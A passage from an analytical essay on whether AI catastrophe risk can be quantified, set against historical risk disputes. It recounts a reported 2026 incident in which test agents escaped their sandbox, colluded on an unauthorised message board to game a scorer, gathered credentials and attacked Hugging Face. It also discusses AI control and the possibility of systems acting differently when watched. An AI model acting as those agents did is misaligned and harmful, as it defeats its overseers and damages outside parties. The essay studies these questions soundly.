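The form of the argument can also affect the answer. Carlsmith discusses the worry that people are reluctant to call any step nearly certain. Someone who gives every step 80 per cent out of caution gets 51 per cent for a chain of three steps, 26 per cent for six and 7 per cent for twelve, even if the chains describe the same events. As a partial check, he restated his argument in three steps and again got about 5 per cent, but he had deliberately kept the two sets of figures consistent. A catastrophe might also happen without one of the steps, and his estimate leaves out people who use AI to seize power or cause mass death, so 5 per cent covers only part of the question.

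Dividing the argument into steps is still useful, because it shows people where they disagree. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto separate claims. One precondition it identifies is that some systems know they are AI and can tell whether they are in training or in use. Experiments can check a claim like that. But the argument as a whole fails both parts of the test, because its figures aren't derived from a measured law and its result ranges from negligible to more likely than not, depending on who supplies the figures.

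### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, who had earlier worked on whether the Earth's survival shows that colliders are safe, made the most direct use of the ignition story in this debate in 2025. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he called on AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, as Compton had done for ignition before Trinity. He said "it's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", and put the probability of losing control at 90 per cent.

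Tegmark and three students made the proposal in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). They call this probability the *Compton constant* and point out that regulators already set numerical limits for other technologies, such as one serious reactor-core accident per 10,000 years of operation.

The history gives little support for the name, since there is no sign that the bomb physicists ever calculated such a probability. Later accounts also changed Compton's limit, which Buck reported as three in a million. Engels and colleagues give it as three in 100,000, though they call the story apocryphal. The Guardian gives it as one in three million, 90 times smaller than the figure in Engels and colleagues.

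The figure of 90 per cent depends on people trying to control a superintelligence by having weaker, trusted systems supervise stronger ones, on the stronger system being ahead by a particular margin, and on success rates from simplified tests carrying over to real systems. Across the paper's tests, the estimated chance of failure for one such margin ranged from 48 to 91 per cent, so Tegmark's figure is near the top of the range. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their settings are simplified and say that more realistic ones would give a better estimate. Catastrophe also requires more than a loss of control, as Carlsmith's last two steps show.

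The paper adds that the danger may recur with each new system. If each has a probability *p* of escaping control for good, and a new one appears at intervals of *τ*, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one-half is

*t*<sub>½</sub> = *τ* × ln(½) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

With one new system a year, that is 69 years if *p* is 1 per cent, 6.6 years if it is 10 per cent, and about 230,000 years if it is Buck's three in a million.

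This calculation is correct if *p* is a real frequency, like the chance of rolling a six. It misleads if *p* expresses doubt about a single fact. Suppose experts think control is equally likely to be easy, making *p* zero, or hard, making *p* 20 per cent. Putting their average of 10 per cent into the formula gives a 12 per cent chance of keeping control through 20 systems. The correct figure is about 51 per cent, because there is a 50 per cent chance that control is easy, in which case it holds for all 20. The same distinction explains why Bethe could say that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" while others looked for a probability.

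Tegmark hopes that if several companies calculate the constant and agree, governments will have the political will to act. Their agreement would be weak evidence if they all used the same method and left out the same thing. Publishing the calculations would still be better than publishing nothing, because critics would have something to correct, as they did with the collider reviews.

### The claim that theory already points to disaster

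Some authors think no more calculation is needed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that developers train AI systems without specifying their goals. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected people for having children, yet people invented contraception. They conclude that a superintelligence would probably want something its makers never intended, would have little use for people, and would be able to overpower them. They also argue that nobody could learn from the first serious failure because nobody would survive it.

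Critics object that people who predict an AI system would defeat humanity cannot say how it would win. Yudkowsky has long replied that a novice who plays a grandmaster cannot predict the moves but can predict the result. He is right that a result can be predictable when the moves are not, but the chess prediction is reliable because people have recorded millions of games and know how often the stronger player wins. No such record exists for contests between humanity and a superintelligence, and a more intelligent attacker might still lack machines, money or time.

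The philosopher William MacAskill replied in 2025 that developers have far more control over training than evolution had over people, because they can inspect, test and retrain a system. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", that pessimists mistake a loose argument about incentives, full of hidden assumptions, for a proof. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though he accepts that the danger is real. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that every test takes place while the system is too weak to take over, so good results are weak evidence of how it will act once it can.

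That answer makes tests less reassuring, but it does not prove that disaster will follow. If we resolve every doubt in favour of safety and assume that training works fairly well, abilities grow slowly and early failures are small, catastrophe no longer follows. Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to think these assumptions are false, but no scientific law rules them out. *The Problem*, an essay that also treats AI as an extinction threat, cites a report for the US State Department and the United Nations Secretary-General's remarks about alarm among researchers. These show that the concern is widespread, but they do not show whether the argument is sound.

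### Can anyone ground the numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the numbers on both sides. In a 2024 essay they argued that a forecast can rest on past frequencies, on a theory that implies the probability, or on personal judgement. Humanity has no record of similar events from which to estimate the frequency of extinction by AI, and no theory of AI comparable to the physics of the bomb. That leaves judgement, and they argued that governments should not base costly restrictions on it. AI Impacts gives similar reasons for the lack of an agreed method. It says that the theory of intelligence is less well founded than nuclear physics, and that nobody has dealt with an intelligence more capable than all humans.

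Carlsmith answers that people cannot avoid betting. A government that allows an activity acts as if the risk were acceptable, whether or not it states a probability. In 2025 the writer Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. Alexander and the group thought it was a mistake to give speculative risks less priority until firm evidence arrives, because it might arrive too late.

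A government may also need less precision than the dispute suggests. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by AI Impacts, said that he might accept a risk of up to 2 per cent if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. Compton's reported limit was three in a million, which is almost 7,000 times stricter. Under that limit, estimates of 1 per cent and 90 per cent lead to the same decision. This argument holds only if everyone's estimate is above the limit. Thorstad's estimate of one in five million is below it, and nobody can use a shared theory to show that he is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that the probabilities lack a common basis. That does not mean the risk is small, because the lack of a theory makes it as hard to prove that AI is safe as to prove that it is dangerous.

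### What an equivalent of LA-602 would need

A mathematical paper from October 2026 shows how much can depend on a single unmeasured number. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a race between the capability of AI systems, *A*, and people's ability to oversee them, *S*. The systems do research themselves. In one example, people divert a growing share of that research from capability to oversight, just enough to prevent runaway growth, and capability then grows exponentially. Oversight improves at the rate

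(share of research on oversight) × *A* ÷ *S*.

Dividing by *S* means that each advance makes the next one harder. The third column below uses this rule, with both quantities starting at 1. The last column leaves out the division by *S*, for the case where advances do not make later ones harder.

| Capability, *A* | Share of research on oversight | *S* ÷ *A* if oversight gets harder | *S* ÷ *A* if it does not |
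|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 13% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1.4% | 98% |

Oversight falls hopelessly behind in the first case, even though it receives nearly all the research, and almost keeps pace in the second. The difference comes from one exponent, which the paper says researchers ought to measure. The paper also calls its use of *S* ÷ *A* to gauge safety "a modelling assumption, not a theorem about alignment". LA-602 had uncertain inputs too, but it could put an upper limit on the worst one because two nuclei have to touch before they can fuse. Nobody has a comparable limit on how fast the difficulty of oversight grows.

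Research on AI control is the closest counterpart to the method of LA-602. Researchers assume the worst case, that a system is trying to defeat its safeguards, and look for safeguards that would hold anyway. They therefore don't have to settle what intentions training produces. A safety case would then argue from evidence that a particular system in a particular setting could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.

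It is harder to set an upper limit on an AI system's abilities. Carlsmith stresses that a capable system with the wrong goals would work against the people trying to contain it. It could look for gaps in their calculations, which hot nitrogen cannot do. For a weak system, it may be enough to show that it cannot do the tasks a catastrophe would require, but there is no measured limit on what a system that can outthink its overseers might try. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that other researchers had set out the structure of a safety case for powerful, possibly hostile systems, but that nobody had demonstrated one as of October 2026.

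## What evidence has settled about AI risk, and where AI falls

AI risk involves several questions that settle at different speeds. Companies already treat some of them separately, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Three parts matter most for a comparison with the four cases. The first is *misuse*, in which people use AI to cause mass harm. The second is *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop them. The third is what level of risk is acceptable. Misuse and loss of control also depend on narrower, testable questions about what present systems can do and how they behave.

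### What present systems can do

Capability questions usually settle quickly, because a tester can set a system a task and mark the result. For example, anyone can score AI forecasts against those of the best human forecasters within months, once the predicted events have happened. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, by November 2026 specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and general-purpose models were about six months behind.

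Evidence has also settled that AI can break into software. By July 2026, OpenAI's models had between them solved 700 of the 898 such tasks in a test called ExploitGym, or 78 per cent. This measure is generous because it counts a task as solved if any model succeeded once. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, likewise found that AI could complete some tasks that would take people weeks.

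These answers apply only to the models that people tested, and better models soon replace them.

### A trial that aged quickly

It is harder to find out whether AI could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public attempt in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models.

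Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and practised forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent. The models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, so those tests were a poor guide to what a beginner could do in the laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

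With only nine successes, the trial could not rule out an important effect, and its result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. People with AI also got further through almost every step. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, a trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had, for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

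A larger trial would take longer to organise, and this one was already out of date when Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, six months after the last session. By December, the newest models they had tested were more than 15 months old. The researchers warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since models, tools and users would all improve.

People could try to adjust an old result for the progress made since, but they have been poor at judging that progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Practised forecasters underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. An adjustment based on most people's expectations would therefore have been too small.

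### What agents did on real systems

An AI *agent* is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. For years it was uncertain whether, outside staged experiments, agents would go beyond what people had authorised. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including one it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round the controls isolating them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

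Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later. On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published their own investigation. According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

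The developer, the victim and outside investigators have all confirmed the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

One confirmed case proves that agents can act outside their authorised scope on real systems, but it does not show how often they do. The agents influenced one another, so the 700 attackers cannot be counted as 700 independent decisions. The agents also had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

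The incident is also some evidence that agents with different goals will seek the same useful things. Some agents began collecting access and passwords for the group, although nobody had given them that goal. But they were far from trying to take over the world. They most often joined the attack to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scorer. The investigators found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve their scores.

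### Whether disagreement has narrowed

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American group, has tested whether discussion brings people's estimates of catastrophic risk closer together. In 2022 it ran a tournament for 169 people, some experts on particular risks and others *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to FRI's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*, few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

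The two groups' later record gives no reason to prefer either one. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had been resolved, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups about equally accurate overall.

In 2023 FRI tried a smaller, more intensive format, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Eleven experts who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, spent eight weeks studying each other's reasons. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

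Timing explains part of the disagreement about AI risk. The worried group put the chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 at 88 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 90 per cent. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. A forecast of when AI will outperform people at most mental work is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate of the risk.

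The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI calculated that the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap on average. Such a finding could even widen the gap, as hypothetical figures show.

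| | Chance that testers find the ability | Risk of catastrophe if they do | Risk if they do not | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 70% | 26% | 6% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 0.8% | 0.04% | 0.12% |

If testers find the ability, the sceptic and the worried expert both raise their estimates of the risk, and the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to 25. The relative gap shrinks, from the worried expert's estimate being 167 times the sceptic's to about 33 times. The July attack was not the event FRI asked about, but it could affect opinion in the same way.

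FRI's 2026 expert survey closed on 10 June, a month before the attack, so it cannot show whether the attack changed anyone's mind. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

| Progress in AI up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
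| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Some well-informed people are far more worried than the median forecaster. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). The panel's 10 per cent was for a less severe event over a longer period, so Hubinger and the panel disagree more than their similar figures suggest. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but said that nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) acknowledges that such forecasts "vary wildly".

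Some of the variation in risk estimates may come from the format in which people are asked to answer. A reader commenting on FRI's tournament announcement pointed out that the public's estimates of extinction risk in its survey were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. An FRI employee replied that experts were probably less affected, but that the size of the effect had surprised the staff too.

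### AI on the same features

The table shows how the three main parts of the AI question score on the features used to compare the four cases, plus one suggested by the histories of ozone and recombinant DNA: whether people can observe the danger at a scale they can survive. A dash means the feature does not apply.

| | Misuse | Loss of control | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The question** | | | |
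| Bounding argument from well-tested laws | No | No | – |
| Natural experiment | No | No | – |
| Short causal chain | Partly | No | – |
| No human behaviour in the chain | No | No | No |
| Hazard stays the same during study | No | No | Partly |
| Asks whether, not how often or how much | No | Partly | No |
| Wide margin | No | No | No |
| *Added: danger visible at a survivable scale* | Partly | Partly | – |
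| **The people** | | | |
| Deadline | Partly | Partly | No |
| Small expert group | No | No | No |
| Secrecy | Partly | Partly | No |
| Analysts have a stake | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the original seven features, misuse and loss of control each score half a point, the same as nuclear winter and gain-of-function research. These scores are again rough judgements, made by someone who already knows the questions are open. A low score does not prove that a dispute will be long, since recombinant DNA scored only about 1 and people still settled that dispute within about a decade.

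Misuse of AI most resembles gain-of-function research. In both cases the risk depends on several uncertain steps, few records exist, and the worst outcome may be a pandemic. But a gain-of-function accident needs only a careless worker, while misuse needs someone who intends harm and can obtain the materials. Governments can therefore also try to block access to those materials. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who asked US lawmakers to require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen orders. However, a funding agency that can stop a laboratory's experiments has much less power over a model with millions of users. The US policy on gain-of-function research exempts most computational work but sets up a group to monitor AI in biology.

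Nuclear winter is the closest match for loss of control. Both have long causal chains, and no one could ever justify the decisive experiment for either. In both, people argue about how far a smaller event can stand in for the large one, as with wildfires for burning cities and the July attack for an AI system that escapes for good. AI is easier to study in that researchers can run a system thousands of times, which they cannot do with a burning city. However, a capable AI system, unlike soot, might behave differently when someone is measuring it, which would make the results harder to trust.

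The argument over acceptable AI risk resembles Kent's dispute with the collider reviewers, who declined to name a limit. The physicists could go ahead without agreeing on one, because theory put the risk from strangelets below even the strictest limit that Kent proposed. The median expert's estimates for AI all exceed Compton's limit of three in a million, but only some exceed the 2 per cent that Scott Aaronson said he might accept. The lowest estimate, 0.08 per cent by 2030, is about 270 times Compton's limit and a twenty-fifth of Aaronson's figure. The highest, 10 per cent by 2100, is five times Aaronson's. The comparison favours AI's critics, because Compton and Aaronson meant the end of humanity and FRI meant the death of a tenth of it. AI Impacts calculates that a 2 per cent chance of extinction equals about 160 million expected deaths, whereas Kent had objected to 120 expected deaths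 in the collider dispute.

Twelve AI developers have policies for keeping risk "at an acceptable level", according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies rely on capability thresholds, which trigger stronger safeguards when a model becomes able to do something dangerous. These thresholds do not specify what probability of disaster a company would accept. But people may be able to agree on a decision without agreeing on the probability. One sceptic in FRI's 2023 project thought a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying warranted the same policies as a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high.

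### Whether testing can settle the question

People who expect evidence to settle the question of AI risk can point out that AI is unusually easy to study. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did, including their written reasoning, and published their findings six weeks after the attack. By contrast, most laboratory infections have no identifiable cause. AI testers can also run far more trials than any laboratory could. Confirming Fouchier's accident rate would take hundreds of laboratories about 10,000 years, but a company could run copies of one agent the three million times needed to show that a failure happens less than once in a million runs.

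AI may also speed up the research. According to Harford, FRI now publishes AI systems' forecasts of disasters, which put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. But AI forecasters have succeeded on questions whose answers soon become known. Governments need answers to conditional questions, such as how a particular law would change the risk. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse when FRI tested them on such questions about a year earlier, and that in November 2026 experts still thought them less accurate than the best superforecasters. Smaller losses caused by AI will provide some check on the forecasts, Harford adds, but they cannot confirm a forecast of extinction.

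The opposing view is that loss of control cannot be settled before someone builds a system too dangerous to test. Good results from weaker systems would not show how a stronger one behaves, and a bad result from the stronger one might come too late. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the July investigators gave a personal view that the attack was a major warning and might be the last.

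The attack supports this view because it happened during a safety test. OpenAI was measuring how dangerous its models were, using weaker safeguards to see their full abilities, and the test harmed another company. The attack also weakens the argument from millions of runs. That calculation assumes the runs are independent, but the agents in July found a way to cooperate even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. A million runs in which no agent finds a way to cooperate would be weak evidence about a run in which one does.

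Still, some things about AI risk can be learned in advance, and the pessimistic view is too strong if it rules this out. The July failure was serious but survivable, and it exposed a danger that OpenAI had not fully recognised. Ozone research progressed similarly once people could see damage over one continent. Whether AI follows that pattern depends on whether its abilities grow slowly enough for other failures to come before an irreversible one.

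### Three ways to make the question smaller

A safety case might bound the risk from one AI system in one setting, though nobody can bound the risk from every possible system. The method comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). For AI, a safety case would have to show that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe or that the safeguards would prevent one.

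The July attack shows how easily a premise of a safety case can fail. If OpenAI had written a safety case in June that assumed agents without internet access could not reach outside computers, or that agents in separate tests could not communicate, either assumption would have been false. Careful reasoning in the rest of the argument would not have corrected the error.

The formula for argument error shows how demanding the standard is. Suppose that a sound safety case reduces the risk to zero, and that a flawed one leaves a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. To meet Compton's limit of three in a million, the chance of a flaw would have to be no more than

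(3 × 10<sup>−6</sup>) ÷ 10<sup>−2</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup>,

or 3 in 10,000. The 1 per cent is invented, and a system too weak to do much damage would need a less reliable argument. This is a good reason to begin with weak systems.

Outside evaluators could find flaws that a company misses. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for their investigation, which meets part of Kent's demand for reviewers without a stake. But OpenAI supplied the data, and the agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in extended and how the company planned to prevent another. Almost all the data came from a single week, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. The investigators could therefore confirm what the agents had done that week, but not whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. METR has since asked companies to log such incidents systematically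 and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

Evaluators would also have to show that they find the flaws that exist. One way to test this would be to plant known faults in a safety case. If the evaluators found all 20 planted faults, they might still be missing up to 14 per cent of such faults, by the same reasoning as for the bridge. If one safety case in twenty had a serious flaw, the chance that a flaw survived the review could then be as high as 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.7 per cent. That is more than 20 times what Compton's limit allows in the example above, so outside review would have to be combined with other protections.

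The third approach is to limit deployment. A company or government can restrict who uses a model, or delay its release until there is better evidence. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already on the market. FRI's median expert gives a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first release of a model on safety grounds by 2030. OpenAI has asked for mandatory national safety requirements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

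A limit on deployment would not have prevented the July attack, because the main model involved was never meant for release. Any limit meant to bound the risk therefore has to cover training and internal testing too. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run while it looked for "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models would act as intended, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI also says that stronger security has brought "great cost and delays" to its research. But a pause by one company bounds only that company's risk, and OpenAI expects models from other developers, including some that anyone can download, to have comparable abilities soon.

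### Dates for the parts of the AI question

| Part | Raised | Quantified | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a particular model can do | With each new model | Usually within months | Often within months for that model; reopened by the next one |
| Whether agents act outside their authorised scope on real systems | By 2008, in theory, by Omohundro | No agreed rate | August 2026 for whether they do, at least 18 years later; still open for how often |
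| Misuse in biology | By 2023 | 2025, in the trial by Hong and colleagues, for one part of the chain | Still open in December 2026 |
| Loss of control | 1951, by Turing | By 2021, by Carlsmith, from personal judgement | Still open in December 2026, 75 years later |
| Acceptable risk from AI | By 2023 | By 2023, when Aaronson suggested up to 2 per cent | Still open in December 2026 |
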